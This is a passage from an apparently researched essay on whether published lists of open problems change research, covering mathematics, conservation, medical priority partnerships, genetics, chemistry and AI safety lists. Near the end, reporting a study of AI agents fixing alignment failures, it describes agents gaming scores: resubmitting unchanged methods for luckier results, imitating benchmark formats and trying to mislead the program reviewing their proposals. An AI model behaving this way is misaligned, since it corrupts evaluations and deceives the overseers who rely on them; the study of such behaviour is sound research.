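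By late 2026 this criticism no longer applied to all the solved problems. Bloom had objected to using his site as a measure of AI progress because its problems vary widely in difficulty and importance. But he regarded the AI solutions to the unit distance conjecture and to problems 146 and 183 as a turning point, since all three were famous and many papers had been written about them. His list of 68 then gave AI developers problems that an expert had chosen for their value, though it was still limited to those that he and Epoch AI could state in Lean.

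It is uncertain how much credit the website deserves for these results. Its influence is clearest for obscure problems. Hardly anyone would have looked for an answer to problem 1089 if Bloom hadn't listed it. A 1981 paper had already answered it in a passing remark, apparently without its authors knowing that Erdős had asked the question. Such cases matter little, however. The result on the unit distance conjecture mattered far more, but mathematicians had known about the conjecture for 80 years, and OpenAI could easily have chosen it without the site.

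The K3 list may be more useful for problems between these extremes, which specialists consider important but outsiders have never heard of. In *Undecidability Problems for Semifree DG Algebras*, Manolescu and Rozenblyum settled half of problem 5.16 by showing that no algorithm can always tell whether two algebraic structures of a certain type are equivalent. They credit Aletheia with finding two solutions essentially by itself. Manolescu is a topologist and may well have known the question anyway, but a mathematician from another field could now find it on the list and try the same approach.

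## What happened to priority lists in ecology, medicine, genetics and chemistry

A proof cannot settle questions such as how best to protect a river or care for a sick child, so anyone who wants to know what came of a list of them has to count papers, grants or citations. These counts measure how much the questions were taken up, not whether they were answered. They are also easy to inflate, because a broad question will fit research that somebody had already planned.

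### A hundred questions for conservation

In 2008 conservation scientists and practitioners, mostly from organisations in Western Europe and North America, met to choose the 100 questions whose answers would do most for the world's biodiversity. They published the list in 2009, grouped under 12 themes. Nearly a decade later, *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, by Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, examined how much work each question had received.

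They counted review articles, which summarise the research on a topic. For each question, they searched a database for reviews published since 2009 and judged their relevance from titles and abstracts. The searches returned 23,611 reviews. If a search returned more than 100, they assessed a random 100 and used those to estimate the number of relevant reviews. On average, each question had 53 relevant reviews. Reviews seem a fair substitute for research papers, since searches that found many of one also found many of the other (a correlation of 0.97). But the count left out books, reports and money spent, and it missed useful papers that never mention conservation.

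To measure importance, they surveyed 222 conservation scientists and practitioners. Each person scored ten randomly chosen questions, so each question received about 22 scores.

Research effort was very uneven across the questions. Four of the ten most-reviewed questions were about climate change, while three of the five least-reviewed were about the impacts of conservation projects. Respondents rated freshwater questions among the most important, but few reviews covered them. In a separate search, Jucker and colleagues found that recent publications on conserving marine biodiversity outnumbered those on freshwater biodiversity by 72 per cent. Researchers had also neglected questions about society, such as what happens to conservation as people lose contact with nature.

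In all, 21 questions scored above the median for importance and below it for effort. If importance and effort were unrelated, about 25 of any 100 questions would land in that group by chance. With the actual, weak correlation of 0.29, about 20 would be expected. The result is therefore useful for identifying these questions, but their number means little.

Respondents to Jucker and colleagues' survey gave higher importance scores to topics they knew well, and questions about new technology came last on both familiarity and importance. A neglected question may therefore look unimportant because few people have worked on it. Jucker and colleagues could not tell whether researchers choose the most pressing problems or come to regard their own problems as pressing.

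They also looked at how people had used the list. By July 2016, 229 papers had cited it. Of these, 70 cited it to justify research on a listed topic, 104 to support a general statement that conserving biodiversity matters, and 32 while compiling a priority list of their own. Some of the 70 papers may exist because of the list, but researchers can also cite a list to justify a project they have already started. They made no count for similar questions that the 2008 group had left out. Climate change, for example, would surely have attracted many ecologists even if it had not been on the list.

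### Top tens in medicine

The James Lind Alliance, founded in Britain in 2003, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on research priorities. Each of its partnerships covers one condition or area of care. The partnership collects questions through a survey, groups them, removes those that research has already answered, and shortens the list with a second survey. Participants then agree on a top ten at a workshop.

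*Reflections on the James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership* (Drury, Brown and colleagues, 2025) puts the average cost of a partnership at £60,000 to £80,000. The James Lind Alliance has supported more than 200 partnerships, so writing the lists has probably cost over £12 million.

The broadest follow-up, Tatum's dissertation *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, examined 525 of these priorities and found that 17 per cent had led to funded research. Including other outcomes, such as a funder's brief inviting proposals, raised the figure to 45 per cent. Priorities were more likely to get funding if they were near the top of a list, or if they specified the patients, the treatment, what to compare it with and the outcome to measure.

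The finding about wording supports the case for precise entries, but it has another possible explanation. A question with all four elements is close to a plan for a clinical trial, and somebody may already have been planning that trial. Tatum's summary also doesn't explain how the outcomes were traced, and any missed grants would make the 17 per cent figure too low.

Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance … Priorities?*, matched 452 British studies of childhood cancer, worth nearly £113 million in grants, to the James Lind Alliance partnership's 23 priorities. Studies that addressed the first priority, finding effective and kinder treatments, received £94.2 million. Five priorities received no funding. One of these, which children had ranked first, was making hospital a better experience, for example through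 better food, internet access and open visiting.

All 452 studies matched at least one priority, but this is weak evidence that the list directed funding, because almost any laboratory work on a cancer drug counts as a search for better treatments. Three-quarters of the studies were pre-clinical, meaning they came before any tests on patients. The grants also date from January 2020 onwards, and the partnership only began asking people for questions that year, so funders must have awarded some of the money before the list existed. The five unfunded priorities are more informative, because they show that publication was not enough to bring in money from these funders.

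A similar study of kidney disease found much less agreement. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* found that 17 to 23 per cent of dialysis studies, depending on the source, matched patients' top ten priorities. Dialysis researchers may give less weight to patients' priorities than cancer researchers do, but shares like these are hard to compare between lists. The cancer list had more questions, and its top question was very broad.

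Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research*, reported a mismatch between the treatments prioritised by James Lind Alliance (JLA) partnerships and those that researchers were testing. The trials in their corrected table date from 2003 to 2012 and the priorities from 2007 to 2014, so the comparison mostly describes the problem that the partnerships were meant to fix. It could serve as a baseline for a later comparison.

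The most favourable report comes from a group that could do the research itself. A network of children's emergency departments in the UK and Ireland published its own priorities in 2015, without using the JLA's method. Sloane, Waterfield and colleagues (2026) write in *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* that studies across several hospitals have since addressed most of them. This is the network's own judgement, and the paper gives no count. The network was founded in 2012 to run such studies, so it would have run some of them without the list, but the list may have helped its members agree on which to do first.

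Early counts can also miss work in progress. A group at Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, ran a project in 2015 and 2016 to set priorities for its reviews. *Evaluation of the Cochrane Consumers and Communication Group’s systematic review priority-setting project* (Synnot, Tong and colleagues, 2020) reports that three years later, six reviews matching the priorities were under way but none had been published.

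### Why some priorities found funding

For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (2020), Staley, Crowe and colleagues interviewed 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships. Many who had led a partnership thought they had underestimated the work that comes after choosing the top ten priorities. By the time a list was ready, the money had usually run out and the organisers were tired.

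A strong organisation could keep the work going. One interviewee had led partnerships on both eczema and cellulitis, a skin infection. The cellulitis effort lost momentum without a patient society like the one that supported the eczema work. For chronic Lyme disease, whose cause and treatment are disputed, the patient group could not recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group, and seven years later nobody in the UK had taken up its priorities.

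Someone also had to turn each broad priority into a question that a researcher could answer. One funder issued a call without consulting anyone from the partnership, and worded it so badly that no one could write a proposal. Britain's National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) asked for a survey of how health services manage continence problems in disabled children. Parents pointed out that this would miss everything families do for themselves. The successful application covered this as well, and two parents joined the research team.

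Funders had their own remits and did not support priorities that fell outside them. Even when a funder was willing, some calls drew a poor response, apparently because few researchers had the skills or the interest. This is to be expected, given how much it costs to move a scientist to a new topic. A few charities brought researchers together to build up the missing field.

Staley and colleagues heard of no researcher who had changed plans to take up a priority, or dropped a topic because it was not on a list. Researchers used a top ten mainly to strengthen the case for a study they already wanted to do. Only three interviewees were outside researchers who had worked with a list, so other researchers may well have changed direction. But the interviewers had developed or supported JLA partnerships, and had little reason to play down the lists' influence.

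A priority list can still affect whether a planned study happens, by strengthening the case for it. Some researchers said that a matching priority gave them the confidence to keep applying for a grant. If they would otherwise have given up, the study happened because of the list. The NIHR now has a rolling call for research on JLA priorities, which should make such cases more common. The call also gives applicants a reason to stretch a broad priority to cover a favourite project, a practice that worried some of the interviewees.

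Most partnerships publish their top ten and leave further work to others, according to Drury and colleagues. Their own partnership, on congenital heart disease, went on to set up a research network between hospitals. Drury and colleagues also saw their paper's nearly 6,000 views and 15 citations in two years as a sign that the list was already influencing research, though those figures are better evidence that people had read the paper.

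### Genes that researchers leave out

Geneticists have had a nearly complete list of human genes for two decades, yet most research concerns a small minority of them. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) accurately predicted how many papers had been published on a gene, when the first appeared and how much money the US National Institutes of Health had spent on it, using a small set of the gene's chemical, physical and biological properties and what scientists knew about related genes in laboratory organisms. Presumably some properties make a gene easier to study, and the early papers then make it easier still.

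Many experiments now test thousands of genes at once and produce a table of "hits", the genes that seem to be involved in what the scientists are studying. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that understudied genes are often among the hits, but scientists drop them when they summarise and write up the results. Later studies keep focusing on familiar genes.

A table of hits is much like a problem list without the explanations, since it names targets that other people could investigate. On this evidence, naming them has done little to get them studied. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, researchers likewise ignored human genes that such experiments had linked to the disease, unless the genes were already well studied. However, the experiments were only months old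 and nobody yet knew how important any single gene was, so some may have deserved to be ignored.

A later tool, Find My Understudied Genes, picks out the neglected genes among a scientist's own results. It is better timed than a general list because scientists use it while deciding which genes to pursue, but those genes still have few earlier papers to build on. Testing whether the tool changes what people study would require comparing its users' choices with those of similar scientists who had the same kind of results but not the tool, since download counts don't measure that effect.

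### Chemistry's holy grails

In 1995 the journal *Accounts of Chemical Research* published articles on eight "holy grails" of chemistry, including a room-temperature superconductor. Four chemists assembled the collection, and prominent researchers in each area wrote the articles. The journal returned to the list in 2017 to update and refine it and to add new areas, as Chemistry World's *Behind the data* explains.

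For the 25th anniversary of the list of chemistry's "holy grails", *Chemistry World* interviewed researchers and collected publication data from 1995 to 2020. Its article *The holy grails of chemistry* concludes that chemists have obtained some of the grails, "depending on your point of view", and that many others are still open. The qualification is fair. Chemists could agree on whether a material superconducts at room temperature, but nobody can say exactly when they will have met another of the goals, manipulating matter at the level of atoms and molecules.

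One grail was C–H activation, which means making a chosen carbon–hydrogen bond react. Organic molecules are full of these bonds, so a chemist who could pick any one of them could alter molecules almost at will. Chemists had already used several metals for this by the time Robert Bergman wrote the 1995 article. Chemistry World's *Picking and choosing which bond to target holds the promise of transforming organic molecules at will* describes a surge of interest from the late 2000s, more than ten years after the list appeared.

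A delay that long has more than one possible explanation. Students who read Bergman's article in 1995 could have been running laboratories by 2008, or better catalysts may have drawn in people who had never seen the list. The magazine's data begin in the year of publication, so they cannot show whether interest was already rising. They also leave out comparable goals that the editors did not choose.

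Richard Zare, one of the four, believes that naming holy grails inspires people to pursue them. But in *Twenty-five years ago he curated chemistry's holy grails*, he also admits that one person's grail may be "another person's twisted journey to nowhere". List-writers who revise their own list can drop or reword such a goal. They should keep the old wording beside the new, or later readers won't be able to tell whether chemists reached the goal or the editors changed it.

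### How to isolate a list's effect

None of these follow-ups compared listed questions with similar unlisted ones before and after publication, although the comparison is simple in principle. The figures below are invented.

| | Papers in the five years before | Papers in the five years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 listed questions | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| 50 similar unlisted questions | 100 | 130 | +30 |

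The list produced an estimated 50 − 30 = 20 extra papers, because work on the listed questions grew by 50 papers while work on the unlisted questions, in the second row, grew by 30. This assumes that both groups would have grown equally if nobody had published the list. List-writers may well choose questions that are just becoming popular, in which case the estimate is too high. Yearly counts from before publication would help to reveal this, because work on the listed questions would already be growing faster.

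The list may also draw people away from the unlisted questions. Suppose each group would have had 140 papers without the list, and the list moved ten papers from the unlisted group to the listed one. The counts would then be 150 and 130, as in the table. The list would appear to have added 20 papers, although only ten had moved and the total was unchanged. A researcher could check for this by counting papers across the whole field, or by publishing lists in some fields and not in others.

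As with the K3 list in topology, the rejected questions would make a good comparison. JLA partnerships usually take about 20 questions to the final workshop, and the one ranked eleventh is probably about as important as the one ranked tenth. Bish and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison. Priorities 6 to 10 on the children's cancer list attracted about £5.0 million and priorities 11 to 15 about £8.1 million, so making the top ten brought no visible advantage. But one or two large grants could reverse the result, some of the money came before the list, and the partnership published all 23 questions. The same comparison across a hundred partnerships would be much more convincing.

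Publishing a random half of a prepared list would be better still. The list-writer would finish all the entries, pair them by subject and by how much work they already attract, and toss a coin to choose which one in each pair to publish. Any large difference between the halves would then be due to publication or to chance, because the list-writer's judgement would not affect the choice. After five years, people who did not know which entries had been published would count the work on both halves. They could not use citations of the list, because nobody can cite it for a question it leaves out.

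One list would rarely contain enough questions to detect the effect of publication. If 10 per cent of questions get funding without a list, and publication raises this to the 17 per cent Tatum found, the gap is seven percentage points. With 50 questions in each half, chance alone would often produce a gap that large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, the study would need about 370 questions in each half. If each partnership brought 20 good questions to its workshop and published ten at random, just under 40 partnerships would be enough, a fifth of the number the JLA has already run.

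The test would work only if the people who wrote the questions kept the unpublished half secret. Patients who had spent a year choosing priorities might reasonably refuse to withhold half of them, even for a few years. In that case, a partnership could publish its whole top ten and randomly choose five for extra help, such as a workshop to turn them into research proposals. This would measure the effect of the follow-up work rather than of the list itself. Many of Staley and colleagues' interviewees wished they had planned for such work.

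## What AI safety problem lists have produced

Writers on AI safety kept publishing problem lists after the early dispute over secrecy, each for a different kind of reader. MIRI wrote its 2014 technical agenda for mathematicians and philosophers willing to learn its way of thinking. Neel Nanda wrote his list of 200 problems for people who had never done research in his field. The intended reader affects how large each problem is and how easily anyone can trace later work back to it.

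### Six lists and their readers

MIRI's agenda covered six topics, each large enough to occupy a group for years. MIRI's own researchers made the main advance on one of them in 2016 with logical induction, and they would almost certainly have worked on that topic without a published agenda. Outsiders did work on another topic, how to build a system that accepts correction. It includes the shutdown problem, on which Elliott Thornley proved two theorems for the AI Alignment Awards. But the contest's organisers had written a new explanation of that problem and offered prize money, so the agenda was only partly responsible for his result.

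*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Paul Christiano and five co-authors, described five problems for ordinary machine-learning researchers, using a cleaning robot as the example. Four were about keeping a system from causing side effects, exploiting flaws in its reward, exploring dangerously or failing in unfamiliar conditions. The fifth was scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when people can check only a little of its work. Readers could turn most of these problems into experiments, and in 2017 a DeepMind team built small test worlds for several of them.

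Two of the five problems, reward hacking and scalable oversight, are still current. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of language models, including reward hacking, in which a model exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. They did not include scalable oversight because it is hard to tell whether work on it has succeeded.

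*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) grouped its problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems around AI. A later version rated each problem for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Neglectedness is a rough estimate of A, the value of the work a problem would get without the list, so these ratings help readers choose problems where extra work would be valuable. The ratings go out of date, and do so sooner if the list draws people to the neglected problems.

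Two large surveys appeared in journals in 2025. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* covers technical work that would help people oversee AI, such as ways to verify what a developer has done, and is for funders as well as researchers. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) surveyed research that examines the internals of neural networks to learn how they compute. The 29 authors came from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, universities and non-profit groups. They presented their problems as ones the field might benefit from prioritising. A group this large is less likely to have the blind spots of a single author, but its members also do much of the field's research, so if they later work on the listed problems, that will be weak evidence that the survey changed anything.

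| List | Main readers | Size of an entry | Traceable uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agenda (2014) | Mathematicians and philosophers | Years | Logical induction, by MIRI itself; theorems on shutdown, through a contest |
| *Concrete Problems* (2016) | Machine-learning researchers | A research programme | Test worlds for several entries |
| *Unsolved Problems* (2021) | Machine-learning researchers choosing a topic | A research programme | Hard to separate from the growth of the field |
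| Nanda's 200 problems (2022) | Newcomers | Days to months | 29 problems with recorded work by January 2025 |
| Technical AI governance survey (2025) | Researchers and funders | Varies | Too early to judge |
| Interpretability survey (2025) | Specialists | Varies | Too early to judge |

The lists with the broadest entries are the hardest to judge, because almost any paper on making AI systems robust fits a heading in *Unsolved Problems*, just as almost any laboratory study of a cancer drug fitted the top priority for childhood cancer.

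### Why citations mislead

Citation counts can mislead as a measure of these lists' uptake, because a paper can cite a listed problem without working on it. Chen and colleagues, for example, cite ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of ARC's 2022 contest, as an example of work they did not attempt.

The conservation list suggests how far citation counts overstate the research a list produces. Only about 30 per cent of the papers citing it did so to justify research on a listed topic. If the same share held for an AI safety list with 1,000 citations, about 300 would come from work on its problems, and some of that work would have happened anyway.

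Citation counts also miss work that never becomes a paper. A student who solves a small problem may publish only some code or a blog post, and most of the work that came from Nanda's list seems to be of this kind.

### Two hundred problems for beginners

Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is a series of nine posts that began in December 2022. The posts cover subjects such as very small language models, networks trained to do arithmetic, and networks that play games. Each post explains why its subject matters, gives practical tips and recommends background reading before it lists problems. This format let Nanda explain the context once for dozens of entries.

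He graded the problems by how much work he expected them to need:

- A: a few days to two weeks, for a beginner who has picked up the basic skills.
- B: at least several weeks, but still approachable for a beginner.
- C: harder or vaguer, perhaps an intern's project of two or three months.
- D: ambitious, with only a rough idea to start from.

Nanda called the grades rough and subjective, and said enthusiasm for a problem was a good reason to try it whatever its grade. In his *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, he expected beginners to make progress on any A problem and perhaps on a B. He advised them to skim the posts, pick something they liked and start, because having so many options could stop them from starting at all.

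Nanda also warned that some newcomers wrongly think they must master the field before they try any research, while others expect research to be easy and decide they have no talent when they get stuck. He thought a failed project was still worthwhile if the person learned a lot, so a count of solved problems doesn't measure everything he wanted from the list.

He had chosen the problems for this purpose, favouring concrete ones on which a beginner could make progress, and said he had left out many important but vaguer directions. The list is therefore not a ranking of what the field most needs.

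### What volunteers recorded

Jay Bailey, a reader, collected the problems in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, with one column for finished work and another where people could claim problems. Another volunteer made a version with filters, called *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the same title as a later survey. This version lists 339 problems, well over the 200 in the spreadsheet's title. Of these, 64 are graded A, 169 B, 91 C and 15 D. Nanda thought a beginner could approach the problems graded A or B, which make up more than two-thirds of the list.

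In July 2023 a user of the prediction site Manifold opened a market titled *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). Although the title uses the word "solved", the rules counted any problem with existing work. According to the market page, 12 problems had some when the market opened. On 1 January 2025 the user counted 29, 28 in the spreadsheet and one only in the other tracker. The user divided by 200 and settled the market at 14 per cent. Dividing by the 339 problems in the tracker gives 8.6 per cent.

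The first 98 problems in the spreadsheet show where that work went. They cover three of the nine categories and the start of a fourth. In September 2025 about 19 of them had existing work:

| Category | Grade A | Grade B | Grade C | Grade D | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small language models | 0 of 3 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 1 | – | 0 of 23 |
| Mechanisms in real language models | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 13 | – | 6 of 38 |
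| Networks trained on algorithms | 5 of 9 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 2 | 11 of 33 |
| Superposition, first four problems | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | – | – | 2 of 4 |
| Total | 8 of 18 | 8 of 54 | 3 of 24 | 0 of 2 | 19 of 98 |

(Superposition is a network's apparent habit of storing more features than it has dimensions to hold them. The grades come from the filtered tracker, which replaced Nanda's ranges, such as B–C, with single letters.)

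People had recorded work on 44 per cent of the A problems but only 15 per cent of the B problems, which suggests that they used the difficulty grades or that Nanda judged difficulty well. The algorithmic problems were the most popular. One is to work out how a small network sorts a short list of numbers, and a solver can check an explanation against what the network does. Nanda had said that such problems were cleaner and easier than studying real language models, but less useful. Beginners may have been right to start there, but the streetlight effect would produce the same pattern.

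Nobody had recorded any work on the 23 problems about very small language models, although Nanda had written a post arguing for studying such models. A beginner may find it harder to know when one of these problems is finished. For example, one is to see how far someone can get in working out what a single neuron does.

### How far to trust the tracker

The figure of 19 is probably too high in some ways and too low in others. Two of the 19 problems, both about addition, link to the same explanation, so one piece of work counts twice. The row for problem 3.3 is missing its question and contains links about finding the largest number in a list, which seem to belong to problem 3.5. Elsewhere, volunteers wrote only that a paper "may tackle" a problem or that a project seemed to partially solve one.

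Only five of the 19 problems link to a research paper, and the spreadsheet doesn't record whether the papers' writers had seen Nanda's list. The rest link to smaller work such as code, blog posts, hackathon projects and what appears to be a university coursework project. The people who did this smaller work are more likely to have started from the list, since a specialist would have had less reason to choose a beginner's problem.

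The tracker is also incomplete. It lists no work on problem 3.20, about a network trained to play the board game Othello, although Nanda co-wrote a 2023 paper on how that network represents the board. Even if volunteers recorded only a third of the work, and the true count was 87 rather than 29, about three-quarters of the 339 problems would still have been untouched.

The earlier count of 12 is plausible but hard to confirm, because few people dated their finished work. At least five of the 19 problems link to work from after July 2023, so probably no more than 14 had any linked work when the market opened. The two counts agree if volunteers added a few of the undated links later.

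Claims often became outdated. Bailey had asked people to date their claims so that others could tell a recent interest from one that was two years old. In September 2025, nine of the 98 problems had a claim but no finished work. At least six of those claims were more than a year old, and the oldest was from May 2023. The two trackers also listed different claims. In March 2026, the newest claim in the filtered version was from April 2024, while the spreadsheet had several from 2025. Someone checking only one tracker could easily have duplicated another person's project.

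### Nanda's later view

In a note added to his list in July 2024, Nanda called the list fairly out of date and said he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. It did not discuss sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's tangled internal activity into simpler parts, and which he by then considered one of the more interesting areas. He hoped to write a second version one day.

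Nanda's list had lasted about 19 months. Mathematicians solved some Kourovka problems after half a century, but those problems concern mathematical objects that do not change. Many of Nanda's problems concern particular models and techniques, so a beginner who spent three months on one in 2025 might have learned outdated skills.

He also co-wrote the 2025 survey, which has 29 authors. The survey is a newer guide to the field, but it reviews the frontier of research, so it doesn't replace a list that gives a student a two-week project. Nobody seems to have counted how many people who used the 200 problems stayed in the field, which would be a better measure of a list for newcomers than the number of problems solved.

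### How people use lists now

Students and teachers use lists to find projects. In the spreadsheet, one person claimed a problem about closing brackets as a project for an AI safety course, and another claimed an Othello problem for a bachelor's thesis. Both needed a topic by a deadline, so they had more reason than an established researcher to choose a listed problem. Without the list, they would have done some other project, so the list's effect is the difference in value between that project and the one they chose.

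Funders use lists to describe what they hope to support, as the UK AI Security Institute did for the Alignment Project. The institute's alignment team has promised to keep its list of open problems updated. A funder is better placed to do this than a volunteer, because its staff have to read about recent work to judge proposals. But the promise is most useful to readers if the updates continue when the institute is not offering funding.

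By 2025 there were enough collections of AI safety project ideas for someone to publish a "list of lists", as Aird had already done for effective altruism. An index like this helps readers who don't know where to look, but it also directs them to any outdated ideas in those lists unless its compiler checks them.

### Are problems scarce?

A new list helps most where people lack problems to work on. But Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting research directions than researchers, and that human researchers are the bottleneck. They had an interest in saying so, because they were introducing AI agents meant to do some of that research. Still, they work in the field, and the hundreds of untouched problems on Nanda's list fit their view.

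Supervision seems especially scarce. Nanda wrote that good research is hard to learn without a mentor, that mentors are generally hard to find, and that he had little capacity to mentor people himself. The studies of GitHub also suggest that expert help matters, since newcomers were more likely to solve a task when an expert had joined the discussion. Money matters too, because while a student can work on an A problem over two weekends, few people can spend a year on a C or D problem without a salary.

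A simple model shows why it matters which of these is scarcest. Let P be the number of usable problems, M the number of mentors, s the number of projects each can supervise, F the money available and c the cost of a project. If every project needs all three, then

projects = min(P, M × s, F/c)

A hypothetical field with 300 open problems, ten mentors who can each supervise four projects, and funding for 60 projects can support only 40. Adding 100 problems would not change that number, but adding one mentor would raise it to 44.

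But if only 30 of the 300 problems are usable, meaning up to date and clear enough to start on, then problems are the constraint and another mentor adds nothing. Some evidence supports this view too. Nanda's list was out of date in less than two years. Wentworth doubted that 50 researchers would agree on what counted as a solution to a central alignment problem. Of the seven algorithmic problems that Nanda labelled as being for beginners, six had finished work or a claim by September 2025. Newcomers had nearly used up the small problems with checkable answers but had left many vaguer ones alone.

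Loosely described problems are plentiful, but precise, current ones may well be scarce. A newcomer who has an average list would probably benefit more from a mentor than from a second list, partly because a mentor can say which entries are out of date. This could change if AI systems do much of the work. List-writers would then need to specify problems well enough for a machine to work on them, as Chen and colleagues did.

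### Ten specified problems for AI researchers

The study, published in August 2026, gave AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix in small language models. These included reward hacking, deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Public benchmarks already existed for all ten.

The briefing for each problem contained what a good list entry needs. It defined the behaviour to fix, named three to five benchmarks with the model's starting score on each, and stated the rules. The agents could not train on benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also hid one further benchmark from the agents to test whether an improvement was real.

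For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap (0.3/0.6). The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed across the benchmarks. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together. Closing 60 per cent of each gap scores 0.6. Closing 90 per cent of two gaps and none of the third scores zero, although the ordinary average is also 0.6. An agent therefore could not neglect any benchmark. A method also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

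Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum and a leaderboard. For each attempt, an agent proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the bad behaviour in almost every case when tested in longer simulated conversations. The improvement did not generalise when agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of several. People who write problem lists should therefore include several different tests of success for any entry they want AI systems to work on.

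### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea and use AI to search for papers and help with the writing, but the concept had to be their own. The team then carried out each idea as written, training the model with three random seeds.

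The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. This was a serious handicap because an idea that greatly improved two benchmarks but slightly worsened the third scored zero. An agent with that result could adjust its method and try again.

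The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, whereas people had contributed about four ideas per failure. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is, so the AI's lead over the human researchers looks larger than it is. If all the methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly along a bell curve, the best of 150 would be expected to score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only about one. Luck cannot explain the whole result, because the winning methods also improved on the untrained model in tests that the agents had not optimised for. Chen and colleagues add that their volunteers may not represent the strongest researchers, who might do better with more time and resources.

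The difference in cost is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting roughly 75 hours of GPU time for training. They produced and tested about 150 methods. A researcher paid $150 an hour cost $1,200 for the eight hours spent on one idea. Neither figure includes the work of choosing and validating the benchmarks, which the list's writer does.

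### What the agents did with the problems

The team also started 30 runs from the human ideas, one per run, and these scored about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these. They note that the comparison does not test whether human ideas help at all, because every agent had read the published literature, which is mostly human ideas. For deception, the best human proposal and the best AI method shared the same central mechanism.

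Agents working on the same failure also tended to choose similar approaches, much like Kitcher's chemists. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods were variations of one approach that already dominated the literature. In two extra runs, a second AI model rejected any proposal that was not novel enough. The resulting methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. Someone who gives one list entry to many agents may therefore have to force them to try different approaches, and cannot be sure that this will help.

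The agents seemed to benefit from a record of earlier attempts, as people do. In tests on sycophancy, removing the shared forum lowered the best result from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent of the possible improvement, and removing the literature survey lowered it from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each result comes from a single run, so these findings are only suggestive.

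Monitors detected cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. One lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but the monitors found no cheating behind any of the winning methods. A list-writer who pays for AI solutions by score should expect similar behaviour and keep some tests hidden.

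### Which listed problems suit AI

These results apply to problems where a computer can measure success, and Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly for that reason. An early title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, sounded broader than the later one, which mentions only "well-characterized" failures. The benchmarks are also imperfect proxies for a model's behavior in real use. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* notes that the team did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

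In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet had been optimising for that audit, so the gap in overall alignment may be much wider than seven points.

Many entries on these lists have no such score. Chen and colleagues name scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge as tasks where people struggle to judge the work, so an AI agent's mistakes could go unnoticed. New or rare failures have no benchmarks, which leaves the agents with nothing to optimise for. The team suggests building a tool to turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test.

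Writing tests of this kind may become one of the more useful things a list-writer can do. Once a failure has several good benchmarks, any company with capable agents can work on it without waiting for a list, so A is high and another list adds little. But if a list-writer finds the first way to measure a failure, people and AI systems can start on a problem they would otherwise have left alone.
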